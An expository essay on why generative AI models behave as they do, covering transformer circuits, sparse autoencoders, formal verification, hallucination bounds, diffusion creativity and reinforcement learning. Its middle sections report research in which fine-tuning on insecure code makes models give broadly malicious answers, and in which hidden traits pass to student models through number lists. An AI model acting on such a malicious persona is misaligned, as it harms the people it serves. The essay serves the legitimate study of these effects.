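# Why generative AI models behave as they do: the open questions and what formal methods can contribute

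## What a generative model is and what it would mean to explain one

A generative model is a trained neural network that produces text, images or other data by sampling from a learned probability distribution. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, write it as a function $M : X \times R \to Y$. The function takes an input from one medium $X$, such as text, and a source of randomness $R$, and returns an item in an output medium $Y$, such as text or 512-by-512-pixel images. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, both media are text.

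Developers can see every number inside such a model, yet they often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Even a very small behaviour shows the difficulty. A decent language model closes the Python string in `print("hello` with a double quote and the one in `print('hello` with a single quote. What would count as an explanation of that?

### Tokens, logits and sampling

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of characters: a word, a punctuation mark, or a fragment with no meaning of its own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network takes the sequence of tokens and returns one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $\ell_t$ into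 probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

Suppose that after `print("hello` the double quote has logit 6, the single quote has logit 2, and every other token has a far lower logit. The double quote then has a probability of about 98.2%, and sampling will produce the wrong token about once in 56 draws. A developer who always takes the token with the highest logit will never see that error. Proving that the right quote has the highest logit therefore doesn't prove that the model will always write it.

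### Inside a transformer

Modern language models get from tokens to logits with an architecture called the transformer. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use heavily). These vectors form the residual stream, and a stack of blocks edits them. In the notation of Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, block $k$ makes two updates:

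$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k)$$

Here $H_k$ is a matrix with one column per token. Both updates are additions, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. (The equations leave out the normalization steps that rescale the vectors along the way.)

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's column. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by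 a second matrix. Each of the numbers between the two matrices is called a neuron. After the last block, one more matrix converts the final vector into logits.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a small model on Python code while forcing most of its weights to zero, and found how it uses this machinery to close a string. In the earliest MLP layer, one neuron detects quotes, since it is positive on both kinds of opening quote. Another classifies them, since it is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The last token supplies a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value favours a double quote as the next token, and a negative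 value favours a single one.

These weights come from training. In pretraining, developers start from random numbers and show the network an enormous amount of text. After each prediction of the next token, an algorithm adjusts every weight in the direction that makes the correct token slightly more likely. In post-training, they continue on narrower material: examples of instructions with good responses, people's ratings of the model's answers, and, for reasoning models, practice at writing out intermediate steps before answering. A diffusion image model starts from random noise and refines the whole picture over many passes, instead of adding one token at a time. To train its network, developers add noise to images and have the network estimate what to remove.

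### Why reading the weights is not enough

Anyone who holds a model's weights can inspect everything it computes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the available data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, since the rules are all visible but interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways.

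Some people think even this overstates the mystery. Axios' *AI's scariest mystery* (2023) quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who called the black-box nature of neural networks "vastly exaggerated" and blamed culture and funding for how little anyone had reverse-engineered. He is right that access is not the problem, but the best-understood circuits have come from models that researchers trained specially for the purpose. When Gao and colleagues pruned ordinary dense models with the same pretraining loss as the specially trained ones, they found circuits roughly sixteen times larger for the same tasks.

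Neurons in ordinary models are hard to interpret because they fire for unrelated inputs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading hypothesis is that they result from superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, two neurons can carry three concepts if the concepts are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair of vectors has a dot product of −1/2, so if only one concept is present at a time, a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the interference. But neither neuron represents a concept on its own. Individual weights are also hard to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports experiments that support per-weight explanations for a large share of the parameters in weight-sparse models but not in dense ones,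 where one weight can serve many circuits and do something different in each.

Researchers are therefore looking for better units than neurons and weights. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activations that researchers claim stands for one human-understandable concept, such as "inside a double-quoted string". A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. The circuit that Gao's team drew for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single nonzero weight.

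To find features in dense models, researchers usually train a replacement network, a sparse stand-in for part of the original. The two common kinds have nearly the same equation. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream itself:

$$\mathrm{SAE}_k(H_k) = W^{\text{dec}}_k\,\phi\!\left(W^{\text{enc}}_k H_k + b^{\text{enc}}_k\right) + b^{\text{dec}}_k \approx H_k$$

A transcoder has the same form, with its own parameters, but reads the MLP's input and imitates the MLP's output:

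$$\mathrm{TC}_k(H'_k) = W^{\text{dec}}_k\,\phi\!\left(W^{\text{enc}}_k H'_k + b^{\text{enc}}_k\right) + b^{\text{dec}}_k \approx \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k)$$

The encoder matrix maps each token's vector to a much longer one. The function $\phi$ and a penalty during training leave only a few entries of the longer vector active, and the decoder maps it back. Each entry is a candidate feature, which software labels by summarizing the inputs that activate it. An analyst's findings describe this approximation, so they apply to the model only as far as the "≈" holds. It can fail, sometimes after a single word in the input is replaced with a synonym.

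### Three meanings of "why did it do that"

Suppose the model closes `print("hello` with a double quote, and someone asks why. They may want to know which computation produced the mark. The answer is the circuit, which consists of a detector, a classifier, and a head that copies the classifier's value. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, study this question. They can test an answer on the trained model by overwriting activations and observing the output.

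The same words can also be a question about which training data and objective produced that computation. Python rejects a string that opens with one type of quotation mark and closes with the other, so working code contains matched pairs, and any change to the weights that carried the type of the opening mark forward would have lowered the loss. This explanation is plausible, but examining the frozen weights cannot confirm it. The direct test is to retrain the model on altered data, such as files where strings close with the opposite mark. Researchers have some evidence of this kind for larger behaviours. Holtzman and colleagues point to work that traces a model's tendency to leak its training data to the number of repeated documents in that data.

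We may also want a general law that explains why gradient-based training finds a copying mechanism at all, at what model size it does so, and whether a different architecture would have arrived at the same one. Simon and colleagues want a theory at this level, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from four explicit ingredients (architecture, data, task and learning rule) and predict coarse statistics of training and of the trained network. They cite, for example, the finding that diffusion models with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise, which suggests that the architectures share a bias in what they learn. The theory is still at an early stage. MIT Technology Review (2024) quoted Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who found it "very mysterious" that these models can learn language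 at all.

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A complete description of the circuit that closes strings would not explain why training found it, and a law relating loss to model size would not identify the attention head involved. David Marr's three levels of analysis in cognitive science draw a similar distinction between what problem a system solves and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical substrate it runs on. His levels do not match the three questions here, because procedure and substrate both fall under the question about computation. Formal methods apply mainly to that question, because a proof needs a fixed object and frozen weights are one.

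### The vocabulary of formal methods

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs instead of testing them on samples. It starts with a specification, a precise statement of the property a system should have, and a domain, the set of inputs the statement covers. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, specifies quote closing with a reference program $P$ that returns the correct mark for every prompt in a declared domain $D$. Let $T$ contain just the two candidate marks, and let $d_T(F, x)$ be whichever of them has the higher logit when the model or circuit $F$ runs on prompt $x$. The claim is then

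$$\forall x \in D:\; d_T(F, x) = P(x)$$

One way to establish such a claim is model checking, which explores every state a system can reach and tests the property in each. It suits things like bus protocols and lift controllers, whose states a computer can enumerate or compress. (The "model" in the name is a mathematical description of the system and has nothing to do with machine learning.)

An SMT solver works on formulas. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and the solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data has a solution. The trick is to hand it the negation of what one hopes is true:

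$$\exists x \in D:\; d_T(F, x) \neq P(x)$$

If the solver reports that no solution exists, the property holds on all of $D$. If it finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample, a prompt in $D$ for which the network ranks the wrong mark above the right one.

Abstract interpretation runs the program on whole sets of values at once. If the copied value lies between 0.8 and 1.2 for every double-quoted prompt in the domain, and the logit gap between the two marks is three times that value, then the gap must lie between 2.4 and 3.6. This single calculation shows that the double quote has the higher logit for every such prompt. For neural networks, the technique usually takes the form of bound propagation, which computes such bounds layer by layer. The bounds can be wider than necessary. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, because it doesn't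 account for the fact that both terms are the same number.

Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete. A sound method never reports a false property as proved, and interval arithmetic is sound because its enclosure always contains the true value. A complete method can settle every property of the kind it handles, given enough time. Interval arithmetic can't prove that $x - x$ is below 0.5, because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as independent. An "unknown" result from such a tool is therefore not evidence that the network misbehaves.

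### What changes when nobody wrote the program

Engineers who verify ordinary software have source code with named variables, separate modules, and often comments about what the author meant, but a trained network has none of these. In the string-closing model, the quote detector is channel 985 and the type classifier is channel 460, and people had to discover what each channel does. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, even though they chose circuits that seemed simple, in models built to be easy to interpret.

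There is no written specification either. The training objective is an average over a large body of text and does not mention quotes. Somebody has to write $P$ and choose $D$, and much depends on these choices. With only two marks in $T$, the claim above would hold even for a model that puts most of its probability on a comma. Other behaviors are harder to specify than quote closing. Holtzman and colleagues observe that nobody can say how any person or machine writes a short story, so it is hard to see what a specification for that would contain. An essay in Communications of the ACM (2022) contrasted this with computer science's old ideal of software that is "correct by construction", and expressed doubt that large learned models would ever support provable guarantees about what they can do.

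Transformer arithmetic is also difficult for SMT solvers, which are good at linear arithmetic with branches. Softmax needs exponentials, attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and layer normalization divides by a square root. Real hardware also rounds the results. Somani's proofs about quote-closing circuits apply to an exact real or rational version of the circuit, and he relies on separate tests to show that the floating-point program agrees with it.

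### A science for computer scientists, or a natural history of models

Polgreen (2026), in *The Weather in Australia Is Beautiful, the Kangaroos Are TACAS*, gives formal-methods researchers a professional reason to work on AI: its central problem is correctness, which their community has studied for decades. Simon and colleagues add that regulators will struggle with a technology nobody can clearly describe. Very few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, but universities can study a released one, which is unusually easy to experiment on. Holtzman and colleagues note that researchers can store its complete state, know exactly how each state leads to the next, repeat a run exactly, alter a copy without harming the original, and measure the model without disturbing it. Most of these advantages disappear when researchers must go through a company's interface, since the company can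 change the model overnight without telling anyone. Academic work of this sort therefore depends on open weights, because a proof about a model loses most of its value once that model is gone.

Holtzman and his co-authors draw a different lesson from those advantages. They want researchers to treat models as natural objects and to settle what models do before asking how or why. Their thought experiment is the Newformer, an imaginary successor that outperforms every transformer and has no attention at all. Circuit analysis built around attention heads would be useless on it, much as techniques for reading the gates of recurrent networks became useless when transformers replaced them. A catalogue of behaviours would survive. Formally, a behaviour is a function $B : X \to F$ from inputs to some set of features of the output, and it explains the model to the extent that it shares information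 with what the model produces under a distribution $D$ of inputs:

$$I_D(M(X,R);\,B(X)) = H_D(M(X,R)) - H_D(M(X,R) \mid B(X))$$

where $H_D$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome.

Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend the experimental side of this programme in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They argue that systematically varying a prompt and recording the output distribution is behavioural science, and that its claims are as falsifiable as any claim about weights. They cite experiments with prompts alone, which showed that GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding the same cipher, and that it did far better with the shifts common on the internet (1, 3 and 13) than with others. The second result strongly suggests that the difference comes from the training data.

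The behavioural view is plainly ahead on scale, because prompting works on a model of any size. It is also right that behaviour comes first, because Somani's reference program $P$ is a behaviour in exactly Holtzman's sense, a function from prompts to one of two marks. The camps differ over whether an explanation must hold on average or for every prompt. If a model sees both kinds of quote equally often and picks the matching one 99% of the time, erring equally on each, the rule "same mark as the opener" captures about 0.92 of the one bit in the model's choice. That makes the rule an excellent explanation by the information measure, but it is false as a statement about every prompt. The average is the more useful fact for most scientific purposes, though not for someone who needs to know that a failure cannot happen.

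Holtzman and Tan also object that interpretability has so far mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. A prediction by Gao and colleagues is at least one small exception. They studied a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text, which led them to predict that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model made these errors, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

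## Unanswered questions about what training produces

A model trained on working code predictably learns to match quotation marks, but other results of training are much harder to trace to a source. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and the effects can have little to do with the subject of those examples. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a helpful model behave maliciously, and fine-tuning on lists of numbers can pass on a preference for owls from one model to another. Researchers also disagree about why models state falsehoods, why image models don't just copy their training images, and whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new.

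### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with vulnerable code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The code alone therefore can't be the cause, and what the text implies about its writer seems to matter.

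*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result after training on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, also produced the effect. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, the paper suggests that the model already has some representation of a bad character, which training only has to activate.

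"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after the fine-tuning that made it misaligned. From 2.1 million features, it selected the 1,000 most promising candidates and steered the model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the activations. It identified the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly and named the strongest "toxic persona". Adding that feature to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

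Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the bad training starts. He ran identical answers through an untouched 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with a prompt describing the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious, and extracted the directions in which the activations differed. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Injecting the extracted directions into the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

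This is good evidence that the directions matter, but it doesn't isolate the cause of the broad misalignment, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Nadaf's own code experiments also failed to reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code. The models he trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on educational code gave 4.5 to 8.0%.

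The origin of the persona features is also unclear. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival account, in which fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites another by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that a broadly bad model is easier for the optimizer to reach than a narrowly bad one.

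A precise answer would start from a quantity that one can differentiate. Nadaf pairs each unrelated question $q_i$ with a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$, and measures the margin

$$\mathcal{M}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i}\left[\log p_\theta(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p_\theta(a_i^- \mid q_i)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $B$ for the set of questions. A small update $u$ changes the margin by about $\langle \nabla\mathcal{M}(\theta), u\rangle$. One could hope for a theorem that says which datasets make this positive. Nadaf found that the first update on insecure code raised the margin more than the first update on educational code for 69% of the groups of prompts he tested. Unfortunately, an update on ordinary friendly chat was even better aligned with the margin's gradient (a cosine of 0.0233, against 0.0192 for insecure code). The first step therefore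 can't separate harmful data from harmless data in general. The starting model has to enter the statement too, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predict how aligned the answers will be afterwards.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers from its output, then fine-tuned a student model on them. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, the student came to prefer owls. This effect, called subliminal learning, can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves. In one configuration, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

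Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for the case where both models start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The version here follows the derivation by Li, Ying and colleagues in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss $L$, which might measure how badly it expresses a love of owls:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The student then takes one small step that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, on inputs of any kind. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, the student's step is

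$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta J^\top J(\theta_T - \theta_0) = -\eta\alpha J^\top J\,\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

and it changes the teacher's loss, evaluated on the student, by

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L(\theta_0)^\top \Delta\theta_S = -\eta\alpha\,\lVert J\,\nabla L(\theta_0)\rVert^2 \le 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so to first order the student cannot move away from what the teacher learned.

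A network with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the trait depends only on $w_1$, and the student is trained only to match the teacher's sum, $w_1 + w_2$. The teacher learns the trait by lowering $w_1$ by 0.1, so its sum falls by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights matches the new sum by lowering both weights by 0.05, and so picks up half of the trait without being trained on $w_1$ directly. If the student's sum instead starts 0.3 below the teacher's original sum, the student must raise its sum by 0.2 to match the teacher, which raises $w_1$ by 0.1 and moves it away from the trait.

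The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student learns anything, because $J\,\nabla L$ can be zero. It also doesn't cover students that start from different weights than the teacher, or training that lasts more than one step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines the many-step case in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs that mean nothing. Kitkana and Arora trained the teacher on the digits. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average over 100 runs, where guessing gives 10%. The student's updates pointed slightly in a digit-learning direction on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small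 component, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. So the one-step mechanism seems to drive the whole run here, although nobody has proved that it must.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) and Li's team both treat a shared start as a requirement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have now found exceptions in language models. They counted a run as a success if the student's probability of naming the target animal was higher than that of every control student. Using small Pythia and OLMo models, they got these results:

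| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 points |

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, but it does mean that something else can carry a trait. Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect, though the OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%.

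*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful account so far for larger language models. It shows that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a single vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals tested in one model, four never appeared when the corresponding vector was added directly, and students did not pick up the same four.

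How transfer depends on the training method remains in dispute. Nief's team used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to each weight matrix, and found that transfer vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights, but their model had about one-fortieth as many parameters.

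A full answer would bound the change in $L$ after many steps, using the distance between the teacher's and student's starting weights, the distance the teacher has moved, and how much of that movement shows in the outputs the student is trained on. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, offer a measure of the last quantity, the cross-task susceptibility $\chi$. They reconstruct as much of the teacher's weight change as those outputs allow, and $\chi$ is the fraction of the weight change's effect on the hidden trait that the reconstruction retains. In their image classifiers, $\chi$ was close to zero for convolutional networks, which passed on essentially none of the teacher's hidden behaviour, and about 0.11 for a narrow fully connected network, which passed on 41% of it. They also found that transfer weakens once the teacher has moved too far from the shared starting weights.

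### Confident falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing generation with the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the valid statements, $\mathcal{E}$ the plausible errors, $p$ the distribution of the training text (which contains no errors) and $\hat p$ the model after pretraining. The model's error rate is $\mathrm{err} = \hat p(\mathcal{E})$. For the easier task, take a test set with half its items drawn from $p$ and half drawn evenly from $\mathcal{E}$, and call an item valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of mistakes on this "Is-It-Valid" test,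 then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$ and $A$ is the set of statements that the test accepts.

The proof starts with the errors in $A$. The model gives each of them probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the test wrongly accepts at most a fraction $\hat p(\mathcal{E}\cap A)$ of all errors. It wrongly rejects a fraction $1 - p(A)$ of true text, which is at most $\delta$ plus the probability that the model gives to everything outside $A$. Valid statements outside $A$ account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, because each has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and errors account for the rest. The two fractions add up to $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, and rearranging gives the inequality.

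No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If that rate is 20% and there are 100 million examples, their correction terms come to about 0.02, so with 99% probability a model with $\delta = 0$ errs at least 18% of the time. Some falsehoods have other causes, though. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but a related model that spells the word out before answering counts them correctly.

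The bound depends on calibration. Pretraining keeps the miscalibration $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling some probabilities. Post-training doesn't have to keep $\delta$ small, and the bound may not constrain a model with a large $\delta$ at all. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a forerunner of this work, notes that any model which gives every string some probability will occasionally hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reject the stronger claim that frequent hallucination is inevitable, because a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates.

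So why do falsehoods survive post-training? Kalai and colleagues blame grading. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. A model with confidence $c$ then gains by answering exactly when

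$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } c > t$$

With $t = 0.9$ a mistake costs nine points, and a guess with 60% confidence has an expected score of −3.

The grading argument is weaker than the inequality. It identifies the best strategy on a test, but developers don't train directly on most of these benchmarks, and it would take an experiment to show that different grading changes what models do. The theory also does little to predict which falsehood a model will produce, and arbitrary facts are its easiest case. Researchers have yet to find a similar bound for post-trained models, stated in terms of how the models were graded and how often they abstain.

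### New images from a network trained to denoise

For a diffusion model with a finite training set, the mathematically best way to remove noise is known exactly. Given a noisy image $x$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal denoiser returns a weighted average of the training images $x_i$:

$$D(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

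As the noise shrinks, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight, and the process ends with a copy of it. A perfectly trained model would therefore only reproduce its training images, but real models create new ones, so they must fall short of the ideal in some helpful way.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) identifies two restrictions that would keep a diffusion model from only reproducing its training images. Convolutional networks are local, so each output pixel depends only on a nearby patch of the input. They are also equivariant, meaning they apply the same rule at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser under these restrictions. With it, each part of the picture can move towards a different patch from a different training image, which produces a mosaic.

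Suppose the training set is two four-pixel pictures, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted denoiser can only produce those two pictures. If the denoiser instead computes each pixel from that pixel alone, each one becomes black or white independently of the others, so the denoiser can produce 16 pictures, 14 of them new.

The theory predicts individual pictures, whereas most theories of deep learning predict only averages. After Kamb and Ganguli had calibrated one setting that varies over the course of denoising, their formula predicted the output of trained networks with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 on four standard image datasets. One can therefore calculate roughly which picture a network will produce without running it.

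These results apply to purely convolutional networks. Many image generators also contain attention, which breaks the locality assumption by letting distant parts of a picture influence each other. A large enough network that trains long enough on a small dataset may also start to approach the copying solution, and a theory of the best restricted denoiser doesn't predict after how many steps. A complete answer would bound the distance between the trained network and the formula as a function of architecture, dataset size and training time.

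### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers improve a model's mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. To find out whether this training adds abilities, researchers usually compare the model's pass@k before and after it. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

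*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports such comparisons on several mathematical benchmarks. The trained models solve more problems when $k$ is small, but the base models solve more once $k$ reaches the tens or hundreds. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average at $k=1$ rises from 16% to 45%. At $k=200$, however, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a $1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$ chance of solving the second, while the trained model still solves only the first.

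A plausible reason for this is that when every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts receive the same reward and the update has nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a million tries and makes 16 attempts per round, it will succeed in about one round in 62,500. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current methods mostly preserve the set of problems a model can solve, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points to later evidence that they activate latent abilities more than they add knowledge.

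The opposing side objects that the measurement can count lucky guesses as mathematical ability. Someone who guesses at random among the whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and by that measure finds gains from reinforcement learning at every value of $k$. However, judging the reasoning is much harder than checking an answer. *The Invisible Leash* also describes a camp that attributes the earlier results to domains where base models were already well trained, and expects real gains elsewhere.

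The argument from missing rewards also has a gap, because a model can learn something from the problems it solves and apply it to those it hasn't solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training gets no signal from unsolved problems, but argues that a suitable curriculum can extend what the base model can do. The evidence that training doesn't produce new abilities is therefore evidence about particular training recipes.

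To ask precisely whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a base model, we have to fix the number of attempts, since the softmax gives every token some probability and the base model can in principle write any proof by luck. Let $R_k(M)$ be the set of problems that model $M$ solves with probability at least one half within $k$ attempts, by an agreed standard of correctness. Reinforcement learning adds an ability at budget $k$ if $R_k(M_{\mathrm{RL}})$ contains a problem that $R_k(M_{\mathrm{base}})$ does not. People who disagree about whether it adds abilities often seem to differ over $k$ and the standard of correctness more than over any single result.

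### The case for studying training history

Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, thinks most interpretability work starts too late. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she compares a trained network to an organism, which biologists can't fully understand without its evolutionary history. Some structures may be leftovers from early training. For example, image classifiers develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming, even though they look essential.

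Saphra does not think it is enough to switch off a neuron in the finished model and see what changes. The model may get worse at French because the neuron interacts with many other parts, even if it does not handle French itself. The evidence is stronger if a structure and an ability appear together during training. In a language model that fills in missing words, Saphra saw a type of internal structure form and certain grammatical abilities improve sharply right afterwards. Comparing many training runs also helps, but this requires open models with saved checkpoints, and developers rarely release more than one run of a large model.

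Tang and colleagues' subliminal learning experiments support her. Some checkpoints of the same model were good teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse, a difference that nobody could have found from the final weights.

A proof about what frozen weights compute doesn't require knowing how they were trained, so her strongest claim, that without a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works", is too broad. But the claim does apply to the five questions here, which are all about why training produces what it does.

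### How close each question is to a theorem

The first question is about hallucination. The inequality has already been proved for any base model, but the argument is still weak in going from pretraining to the products that people use.

Subliminal learning is second because the one-step result has precise assumptions and the missing extension to $n$ steps is easy to state. We can express a liking for owls as a loss, such as the negative log-probability of the word "owl", and ask how far that loss must fall after $n$ steps.

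Image diffusion is third, even though its theory predicts individual outputs better than the others do. Kamb and Ganguli derived an exact formula for an idealized denoiser. The formula's agreement with trained networks has only been measured, and nobody has a general bound on how far the two can differ.

The dispute over reinforcement learning is fourth. Once people agree on the problems, the number of attempts and the standard of correctness, the claim about any two models becomes precise, but a sampling experiment would settle it without a theorem. A theorem would have to establish when practice on problems a model can solve helps it with problems it hasn't solved, which amounts to a theory of generalization.

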